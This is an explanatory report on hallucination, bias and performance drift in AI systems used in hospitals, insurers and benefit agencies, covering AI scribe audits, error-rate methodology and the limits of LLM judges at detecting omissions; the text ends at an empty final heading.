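# Hallucination, Bias and Performance Drift in Health and Benefits AI

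## What these systems do and the three ways they fail

Hospitals, health insurers and public benefit agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to write medical records, predict which patients will get worse, read scans, answer questions about eligibility and pick cases for investigation. The same three failures recur across all of this work. A system can state things that its source material does not support (hallucination). It can make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others (bias). And it can get worse at its task after an organisation starts using it (performance drift).

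### Four kinds of system

A risk score estimates how likely something is to happen to a person. For instance, hospital software may combine a patient's pulse, blood tests and age to estimate the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert a nurse when the estimate passes a threshold. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. More than nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Use was much more common among hospitals in larger systems (86%) than among independent hospitals (37%).

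Image readers mark features on a scan. In breast screening, the software outlines a suspicious spot on a mammogram and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. Three quarters of UK radiology departments used AI in 2025, and 58% used it to help find features of interest, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. In the United States, AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that about 47% of 215 surveyed members of the Society of Breast Imaging had adopted cancer-detection software. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

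Text generators run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text in reply to an input. An everyday example is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Andrews (2026), in *Doctors increasingly see AI scribes in a positive light, but hiccups persist*, describes a half-hour checkup in Pennsylvania at which the doctor typed nothing and showed the patient the AI's summary at the end. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of hospitals using records software from Epic, the largest US vendor, had adopted AI scribes by June 2025, though that figure includes hospitals whose parent organisation was still installing the scribe.

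In 2026, 81% of US physicians used AI at work, up from 38% in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years* reports that 28% used it to summarize patients' charts and 19% to draft replies to patients' messages. Benefit agencies in some states are also introducing chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to Axios's *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

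The last kind of system sorts or decides claims. Michigan has begun using software to check cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food-assistance scheme, before money goes out, and aims to scan every case. Officials told Michigan Advance that the software flags discrepancies and eligibility staff make the decision (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). Much of the interest in these tools is financial. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that, under a 2025 federal law, most states that get 6% or more of SNAP payments wrong will have to cover part of the cost of benefits, and that the national error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. APHSA, the association of state and local human services agencies, surveyed states with the Urban Institute in mid-2026. Of the 39 that answered, 16 were putting in tools that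 flag high-risk cases and 15 more were considering them, according to APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*.

Insurers use similar tools for prior authorization, the approval a treatment needs in advance for the insurer to pay for it. In a 2025 survey by state regulators, 84% of 93 health insurers said they used AI, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The regulators' memorandum, Humphreys (2025), *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reports that of 76 companies selling individual plans, 52 were using or exploring AI to approve requests and nine to deny them. The regulators counted ordinary regression models as AI, so some of this software is probably quite old.

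### How each failure arises

An LLM writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. The evidence usually supports the likely wording, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this. For example, notes about chest pain very often record that the patient has no shortness of breath, so an AI scribe may write this after a visit in which nobody mentioned it.

That sentence is a hallucination, or fabrication, which is content that an AI system states as fact but that its source material does not support. For a scribe the source is the conversation, for a record summary it is the record, and for an eligibility chatbot it is the programme's rules. By this definition a hallucinated sentence can be true, and the patient may in fact breathe perfectly well. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*,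 instead count any misleading medical content that a model generates. Their definition suits a chatbot giving medical advice, but the narrower one is better for monitoring because a reviewer with the recording can check whether anyone said something without also having to determine whether it was true.

These errors are hard to catch because they are plausible. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model summarising a published case wrongly listed an irregular pulse among the emergency department findings. An irregular pulse is a plausible finding in that setting, so a physician had to check the summary against the case to identify the error.

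An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the generated text leaves out. Omissions need to be counted separately from invented facts, because a scribe that writes very short notes will include few invented facts but omit many relevant ones. An audit of AI-written notes in Ontario checked for both.

Bias is a systematic difference between demographic groups in a system's errors, or in how people are treated as a result of its output. One cause is unequal records. A predictive model learns patterns from past cases, and if one group has had less access to doctors, its members' files contain fewer tests and diagnoses. The model may then score people with undiagnosed illnesses as healthy.

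Bias can also come from using a poor proxy for what matters. Hospital databases don't directly record need for care, so a developer might predict spending instead. If one of two equally ill people could not get to a clinic, spending on that person may be much lower, and the model will then rank them as less needy. Proxies cause problems in benefits work too. In 2013 Michigan automated its unemployment insurance reviews with a system called MiDAS, which treated any discrepancy in the data, however small, as fraud. It also averaged a claimant's income instead of using individual paychecks, as Michigan Advance recounts, which created more discrepancies. A rule like this most affects people whose pay varies. If irregular pay is more common in one demographic group than in another, the rule produces bias even when the inputs contain no information about the group.

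Performance drift is a change over time, usually for the worse, in how well a deployed system does its task. It can happen because conditions change after a model is trained. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) give the example of a model that was trained on elderly patients and then serves younger ones. This is data drift, a change in the inputs. They also describe new clinical guidelines under which the same patient would receive a different diagnosis. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. The software itself can also change. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave the language model GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions some months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes may have been corrections, so the figure measures instability, not decline, but a hospital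 that had validated the first set of answers would have had to repeat the validation.

### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose a sepsis score runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 go on to develop sepsis.

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, 80 of 170, or 47%. A nurse who answers every alert will therefore find more false alarms than cases of sepsis. The overall percentage of correct results is a poor guide, because this system classifies 890 patients correctly and a system that never flagged anyone would classify 900 correctly.

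Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 0.8, about 80% have the event. In the table, the flagged patients should have an average predicted risk of about 47%. If the software put them at 70%, it would overstate their risk even though it had flagged the same people. Guan and colleagues describe the opposite error. A model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk at a hospital where 20% do. It can still rank patients in the right order, but fewer of them will cross a fixed alert threshold.

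Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. This matters for fraud detection because actual rates of fraud are low, as Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Michigan Advance. If a tool with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screened 1,000 benefit cases, 20 of them fraudulent, it would flag 16 fraudulent cases and 98 honest ones, for a positive predictive value of 14%.

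Analysts check for bias by calculating these figures separately for each group, and for drift by recalculating them each month. For generated text, they instead count the unsupported statements and omissions in each note, and use sensitivity and specificity to measure how well a checker finds them. The checker may be a clinician or an LLM judge, which is a language model that checks another system's output.

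### Why failures are harder to see in live use

Every number in that table depends on knowing who developed sepsis. Developers know this during testing because they use old cases with a reference standard, the answer accepted as correct. A live system works on cases whose answers nobody knows yet.

Some outputs cannot be checked right away. A hospital cannot score a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days are over, and a tumour that an image reader missed may not be found before the next screening round. With MiDAS, the delay in finding errors caused serious harm. In the system's first two years, Michigan charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation and demanded roughly five times what it had paid them. The state's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, and 93% involved no fraud.

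For other decisions, the correct answer is known for only some cases. Carroll (2025), in slides for a meeting of state insurance legislators, cites figures from the health policy organisation KFF on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. Nobody re-examined the other 88% of denials, and appeals against those might have succeeded less often, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The share of all denials that an appeal would have overturned could be anywhere from about 10% to about 98%. Fraud investigation has the same gap, known as selective labels, because an agency learns the truth only about the people it chose to investigate.

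Sometimes the correct answer is never recorded. Nobody writes a separate, correct note of a consultation, so once a clinic deletes the recording there is nothing to check the scribe's draft against. A correct sepsis alert can be recorded as a false alarm because the nurse responds, the patient gets antibiotics early and sepsis never develops. In SNAP, the official payment error rate does not count wrongly rejected applicants, as Michigan Advance notes, so a state could turn away eligible households while its error rate improved.

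Guan and colleagues distinguish two monitoring procedures. When outcomes are known, an analyst compares current accuracy with accuracy at validation and raises an alarm if it has fallen by more than a set margin. When outcomes are unknown, the analyst can only compare the system's recent outputs with its earlier ones. Amanda Renteria, who runs the non-profit Code for America, described a version of the second procedure to Axios, in which benefit agencies watch for sharp drops in the number of people found eligible. Such a drop is a reason to investigate but not proof of a fault, since a change in the rules or the local economy could also cause it.

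In a survey by Chang and colleagues, 79% of hospitals using predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring it after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital did it. The survey did not establish whether these checks would have caught problems.

A hypothetical case suggests how much an ordinary check can miss. A clinic's AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes a week, 100 of them for patients who share a regional accent. At first, 2% of notes contain a fabricated statement, regardless of the patient's accent. Then the vendor updates the speech recognition, and the new version handles that accent badly. It passes fragments to the language model, which completes them with likely wording, and now 10% of those patients' notes contain a fabricated statement. This failure combines hallucination, bias and drift, yet it raises the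 clinic's overall rate only from 2% to 2.8%. A manager who reads 50 randomly chosen notes a week would expect to find one bad note before the update and 1.4 after it, a difference that would take months to distinguish from chance. Fifty notes drawn only from patients with the accent would contain about five bad notes after the update.

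## Auditing AI-written clinical notes for invented and missing content

To audit an AI scribe, reviewers compare a set of its notes with what the doctor and patient said and count the differences. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites reported hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that gap reflects differences in software quality, but much of it probably comes from the auditors' choices about which notes to check, whether to count sentences or whole notes, how to sort and grade errors, and how strictly to define an error.

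### Choosing the notes

To select approved AI scribes for Ontario's health-care providers, the provincial procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical evaluators reviewed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the evaluators found errors in the notes from all 20 approved scribes. Nine added content that nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six of those did so in both.

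These errors had little effect on the outcome. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points available, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a company could score zero on it and still win approval.

Simulated recordings work well for comparing products, because every scribe processes the same words and the reviewers can replay them. But two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate. Supply Ontario also let the companies produce and submit the notes themselves. The companies signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could still have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, so the scribes may do worse in a clinic than they did in the test.

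The number of notes an auditor needs to check depends on the error rate they want to rule out. Suppose a hospital checks 100 randomly chosen notes and finds no invented content. If 1% of all its notes contained some, a sample of 100 would still be clean 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). If 3% did, the sample would be clean about 5% of the time. So by the usual 95% standard, finding no errors in 100 notes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Dividing three by the number of clean notes gives roughly this limit, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean notes. Two clean notes, the most any Ontario bidder could have produced, would be consistent with a rate as high as 78%. These limits assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit for 100 clean notes rises to about 6%.

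Hospitals can also audit notes from real visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The project team asked each physician to rate 20 of their own notes, but most rated fewer, for a total of 356. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, so the method is quick to repeat. However, the physicians relied on their memory of the visit, usually a few hours later, and did not check the notes against a transcript. They probably undercounted omissions, because they would not notice that a remark was missing if they had forgotten it. They had also volunteered to try the scribe, and may have been inclined to like it. The team had public funding and declared no conflicts of interest, though it was assessing a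 kind of product that its own hospital planned to use more widely.

An audit's results also depend on the mix of visits. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and audited the resulting 565 notes. They found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes overall, but the rate was 43.4% for mock consultations between UK clinicians and actors, 28.3% for simulated US visits, and 17% for scenarios that the team had written itself. Two of the scribes also recorded what patients said over the telephone as physical examination findings, across ten consultations. An audit of only face-to-face visits would have missed this, so a hospital should include every kind of visit for which it uses the scribe.

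### Sentences, notes and products

The lowest published rate, 1.47%, is a rate per sentence. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 AI-written notes against the transcripts. Two doctors read each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained something the transcript did not support.

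A doctor signs a whole note, however, and these notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, the chance that all 30 are clean is 0.9853 to the power of 30, or 64%, so about 36% of such notes would contain at least one hallucination. If errors instead came three to a note, the 191 sentences with hallucinations would be in only 64 of the 450 notes, or 14%. A clinic cannot work out from a sentence rate alone how many of its notes need correcting, so auditors should record which note each error came from.

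The choice of denominator matters even more for omissions. The doctors found 1,712 omitted sentences and 191 hallucinated ones, so omissions were nine times as common, at nearly four per note. Asgari and colleagues report an omission rate of 3.45%, only a little more than twice the hallucination rate, because they calculate it as a percentage of the sentences in the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes.

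The 1.47% figure pools results from 18 different set-ups, each used to write notes for 25 consultations, so it is not the error rate of any one product. One set-up, in which the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, and Asgari and colleagues did not develop it further. Another, with a revised prompt, produced one. The researchers work at Tortus AI, a London company, and were testing their own note-writing system.

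Ontario's figures are counts of products. Nine of 20 scribes invented something, but a scribe that did so once counts the same as one that did so repeatedly. The number would very likely have been higher with ten recordings instead of two. Such a count can show that a problem is widespread among vendors, but a doctor cannot use it to judge how often to expect an error.

### Sorting and grading the errors

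In the UC Davis pilot, physicians reported omissions in 18% of notes, hallucinations in 11.5% and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%. An accidental inclusion was something that came up in the visit but that the scribe recorded incorrectly, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Under a broad definition, that example is also a hallucination, because the conversation does not support it. If all the accidental inclusions were like this, between 11.5% and 20.8% of notes would have unsupported content, depending on how many had both types of error. Ontario's evaluators likewise counted wrong drugs separately from hallucinations. Anyone comparing two hallucination rates has to check how each evaluation classified such errors.

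Fox and colleagues sorted their findings into wrong statements (33.5%), additions (29.3%), omissions (23.1%) and irrelevant or misplaced text (7.4%), with the rest unclassified. A wrong statement might give half the paracetamol dose the doctor said. Some errors are harder to classify. In one consultation the doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. The doctor had mentioned the splint, so the scribe did not invent it. Other notes recorded an electrocardiogram as done when the clinic had yet to book it. Reviewers whose form offers only "invented" and "missing" will overlook such errors or split them inconsistently between the two boxes. Adding an "other" box with space for a description would let reviewers record them, and the auditor could divide that category later if one kind of error keeps recurring.

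Severity needs a separate scale, because a raw count gives an irrelevant detail the same weight as a wrong dose. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. By that rule, 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. Major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations, 286 to 84, because there were far more omissions overall.

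The UC Davis physicians rated the harm an uncorrected error might cause from 0 to 5. A note that reported an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram received a 2, and a note that wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes received a 4. Errors rated 4 or 5 appeared in 5.3% of the notes. Taylor does not report whether any patient was harmed.

Such grades depend on who gives them. A physician who co-wrote the three-scribe audit regraded 20 errors that an AI model had already graded, raising four of the grades and lowering none. An outside clinician regraded 12 others, lowering three and raising none. Worked examples for each grade should help graders agree, as should a trial before the audit in which two people grade the same notes and discuss their differences.

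### What counts as an error

Nobody would call it an error if a doctor tells a patient to take a tablet "morning and night" and the note has "twice daily". But reviewers may disagree if a patient mentions sleeping badly since starting a new job and the note has "work-related insomnia". One reviewer may consider the cause a reasonable inference, while another may consider it invented.

Fox and colleagues measured how much a reviewer's standard can affect an audit's result. They first had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, search every note 12 times, once for each of 11 kinds of error and once for any other error. This produced 13,678 candidates, and the team kept the 5,898 that the model rated as important enough. Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, then compared each candidate with the transcript, and a third model decided when they disagreed. They were told to refute a candidate "if at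 all defensible" and to reject it when uncertain. Only 618 candidates survived, in 177 notes, which is the source of the 31.3% figure.

The team then gave 1,295 of the candidates, from a sample of 115 notes, to Claude Opus 5 with a different instruction: keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts were the same as before.

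| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted as errors | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of accepted candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes flagged as having an error from about a quarter to nearly all. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers also differ in strictness, and most audits do not measure by how much.

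Neither figure is the true error rate. The two clinicians also checked samples of the findings without knowing the models' verdicts. The physician author agreed with 20 of 21 accepted errors and the outside clinician with 12 of 12. But they also considered all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Their standard seems to have been closer to the looser instruction, which would make 31.3% a strict count. This evidence is limited, because the 13 came from candidates that the models had rated as important, and clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error.

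The strict instruction also changed the mix of errors. The models accepted 24.6% of the candidates from the search for invented content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can check whether a statement appears in a transcript, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is often a matter of opinion. The team re-examined 40 rejected omissions and found that ten had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Auditors should decide in advance whether a fact that is missing from one part of the note but appears in another counts as an omission. Otherwise, if a penicillin allergy appears in the patient's history but not in the allergy list, one reviewer will call it an omission and another will not.

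Auditors also have to decide whether to count details that a scribe invented to fill in information it did not have. None of the three scribes had access to a patient record, and when a name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, they sometimes invented the missing detail. One note gave the brand name of a chemotherapy drug as the patient's name. A scribe with access to the record would have less need to guess. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

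Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that sells the evaluation tools they build, so they have an interest in persuading buyers that error rates need careful measurement. They have published their instructions and all 618 findings, with the supporting transcript passages, and anyone with an account at a scribe company can repeat the exercise. They have not published the notes, so outsiders cannot check each scribe's figures.

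### Comparing one audit with another

Differences in method can explain some of the disagreements between audits. In earlier audits by Biro, Anderson, Kernberg and their colleagues, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, while in the three-scribe audit they made up 23.1%. The scribes in the later audit may have omitted less, but a rule that rejects most candidate omissions would produce the same result. When Fox and colleagues instead count the share of notes with an omission, they get 15.4%, close to the 18% at UC Davis. The similarity could be a coincidence, since physicians working from memory and AI models working from transcripts would probably miss different things.

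Results from companies' own studies also depend heavily on the rule for counting errors. Fox and colleagues cite Vachhani and colleagues (2026), whose rate of flagged hallucinations in the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when they counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. They also cite Bergman and colleagues (2026), who report that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes and clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. Both teams work for scribe vendors, and each vendor could accurately quote either of its two figures to a hospital.

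An error rate is therefore of little use to a buyer without the rule used to count errors. A fair comparison needs the same reviewers to apply the same rule to the same consultations, and even then the ranking can depend on the rule. Two of the three scribes swapped places when the reviewing model was given the looser instruction. A hospital that follows one scribe over time most needs to keep the rule fixed, because a stricter reviewer who joins mid-year could make a stable product appear to get worse.

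The same applies to comparisons with people. Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best set-ups made fewer major errors than human note-takers, but they took their human figures from other studies, which used different rules. Palm and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to AI and physicians' notes for the same visits, and found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Everyone on Palm's team had ties to the vendor. Their result also suggests that, on some scales, a 20% hallucination rate is no worse than ordinary practice.

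UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a larger comparison by researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, and the AI notes scored especially poorly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

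This is good evidence that the human notes were better, but it does not give an error rate, because the raters' scale also covers qualities such as organisation. Individual scores on this scale can be unreliable. Walker and colleagues (2017), cited by Fox and colleagues, had two raters score each of 220 emergency department notes and found almost no correlation between their scores (0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). With 30 raters, though, random disagreement should largely average out, and it would not favour the human notes in every case. A bigger concern is that people writing notes for a study may take more care than a doctor at the end of a long clinic.

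### Summaries of existing records

Auditors can check an AI-written summary against the patient's file instead of a recording, but the file can be very long. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026), who evaluated a summary tool built into Epic's records software at a seven-hospital health system. The team built an automated detector that splits each summary into single facts and flags the unsupported ones. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary.

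Yesil Science describes these facts as fabricated, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers compared the detector's judgements with physicians' judgements on five summaries containing 295 facts, and the two disagreed on nine facts. That is a good result, but five summaries are too few to show how well the detector works on unusual patients or very long files.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) reports that, of 100 summaries of emergency visits by GPT-4, a now outdated model, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% left out relevant information. These are percentages of summaries, so they aren't directly comparable with 11.79%, which is a percentage of facts. The Epic tool's summaries had an average of seven flagged facts each, so most of them could well contain at least one. The errors in the emergency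 summaries were mostly minor, with an average score of 0.57 on a harm scale that goes up to 7.

The Epic tool used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Clinical records are repetitive, so this does not mean that the tool missed 94% of the information. But a fact that appears only in the unused notes cannot reach the summary, and a detector that starts from the summary will not find the omission. To find omissions, an auditor has to start from the record and list what a good summary would contain. The auditor also needs the version that the clinician saw, because the tool can produce summaries with different meanings for the same case. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of summaries, each pair generated for the same case, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

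Measuring how much clinicians edit the drafts takes less work than an audit, but it is an unreliable guide to quality. At UC Davis, clinicians changed a median of 9% of the words, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which probably reflects their habits as much as the quality of the drafts. Light editing can also mean that clinicians missed errors. In a test on 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, junior doctors edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

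Physicians also write things the record does not support. Williams (2024) compared LLM-written and physician-written accounts of 100 hospital stays. The LLM's accounts had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' accounts were just as likely to contain hallucinations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. One possible reason is that the physicians knew things nobody had yet written down. An auditor who has only the record would count these as invented, even if they were true and the next doctor needed to know them.

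## Checking generated text automatically in live use

Hand audits cannot cover every AI-written note. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites a study by Croxford and colleagues in which physicians took about ten minutes to score one AI-written summary of a patient's records. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one scribe vendor drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing all of them would be full-time work for more than 4,000 people. Checking individual statements takes much longer. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours checking statements about 100 hospital patients against the patients' records, with three clinicians labelling each statement.

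The LLM judge in Croxford's study took 22 seconds per summary, and its scores agreed closely with the physicians'. Vendors now use such judges on live notes. Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, says its judges evaluate thousands of notes a day and that it also collects star ratings and clinicians' edits. A vendor with a million notes a week produces over 140,000 a day, so even automatic checks may cover only a sample.

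### Matching each statement to its source

VeriFact, a system that Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, checks a hospital summary by first splitting it into short claims, such as a claim that staff put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. It splits the patient's earlier notes in the same way and stores the results as a searchable list of facts. For each claim, it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best set-ups. An LLM judge then compares the claim with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed. In this example, the nursing notes recorded that staff had inserted the tube for a procedure, so the judge labelled the claim not supported.

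Each step can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out, and the software derived the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had found no infection around the eyes. If the search misses the relevant fact, a true claim will look unsupported. VeriFact also treats the record as correct, so a misdiagnosis still on file will support the same mistake in the summary. Like the detector used on the Epic summaries, it cannot find omissions.

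HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that the published version of VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a judge can recognise supported statements, but the comparison favours the software because the researchers compared VeriFact with the majority verdict of three clinicians. An individual clinician would probably also agree more often with a majority than with one colleague. In the preprint, the clinicians' 88.5% was for single claims, on which VeriFact scored 88.8%, and VeriFact's best score, 92.7%, was for whole sentences.

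As with the sepsis score, a high overall agreement rate can hide missed errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that if five notes in 100 are unsafe, a judge that misses all five and wrongly flags five others still agrees with clinicians on 90. Most statements in VeriFact's AI-written summaries were supported, so its overall agreement mainly reflects how well it handled supported ones. Among statements that at least one of the three clinicians marked "not supported", the clinicians' average agreement with each other was only about a third. Selecting statements this way automatically lowers the figure, but it still suggests that the three rarely all chose "not supported".

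The test records came from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 and were mostly from intensive care, according to the dataset's documentation (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*). VeriFact did worse on physician-written summaries, agreeing with the reference labels on about 79% of statements even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. Those physicians knew things not in the available notes. A clinician who edits an AI draft may also add such facts, so a hospital would do better to run this kind of check before the draft is edited.

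### Requiring citations

A hospital can also require the software to show where each statement came from. Becker's Hospital Review reports that NYU Langone now links every fact in an AI-written summary to the original clinical note. Abridge offers a similar feature for scribes. When a reviewer highlights part of a note, the software shows the matching part of the transcript, according to the company's white paper, *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, by Oberst, Liang and Lipton. Without this feature, the reviewer would have to search a long conversation they never heard.

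A simple program can flag any statement that has no link and confirm that quoted words appear in the source, but it cannot check whether the source supports the statement. A summary might list warfarin, a blood thinner, as a current medication and link to a genuine note from before the doctor stopped it. To find the mistake, a clinician or an LLM judge has to read the passage, and probably later notes too. Citations do not help with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no link to check.

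### Tracking edits and ratings

Clinicians already correct drafts before signing them, so a vendor can measure edits on every note without creating extra work. With so much data, it can also compare groups of patients. Oberst and colleagues report that the average rating for Abridge's Spanish-language notes rose from 3.7 out of 5 in February to 4.1 that summer, compared with 4.3 for English. Written comments can reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought to measure, such as confusing a parent with an infant patient. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), a team from Abridge and the University of Chicago, used feedback and data from over 21,000 visits to write checklists for LLM judges.

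But edits reveal only the errors that clinicians notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The errors they missed would not appear in an edit log. Edit tracking is therefore most useful for detecting sudden changes. If corrections to medication lists double in one week, somebody should find out why, even though the log cannot show how many wrong doses were missed.

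### LLM judges and missing facts

The most flexible check is to give an LLM judge the transcript and the whole note and ask it to find problems. To test how well this works, Fox and colleagues, the Composo team behind the three-scribe audit, built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202.

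The researchers tried eight judge designs, which differed in three ways. They asked the judge either about unsupported content alone or about missing content as well. The judge gave either a yes/no verdict or a score out of ten, and it answered either once or eight times, with the answers combined. They then measured how often each design scored the flawed note below the clean version of the same note, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

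The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even the best design did little better than chance when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

Checking is harder in live use because there is no clean version of the same note for comparison. The best design overall flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two other designs, which gave yes/no verdicts and looked for missing content, flagged just over 40% of the notes with omissions but also about 32% of the clean ones. Asking about completeness mainly made them flag more notes of both kinds.

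The likely reason is that an omission gives the judge nothing to look up. If a note lists diabetes, the judge can search the transcript for it, but if the note leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing in the text prompts a search for allergies.

This result warrants some caution because Composo sells evaluation tools and the team planted the errors itself. But others have found the same weakness. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite DeLucia and colleagues (2026), whose judges did little better than chance at telling complete from incomplete answers to patients' questions. Even when judges and clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they rarely named the same omission.

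The size of the problem depends on the model. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, the gap between added and missing content remained, but one design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and less than 4% of the clean ones. The original eight designs ran without extended reasoning. Adding it to one design raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs.

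### Listing the facts first

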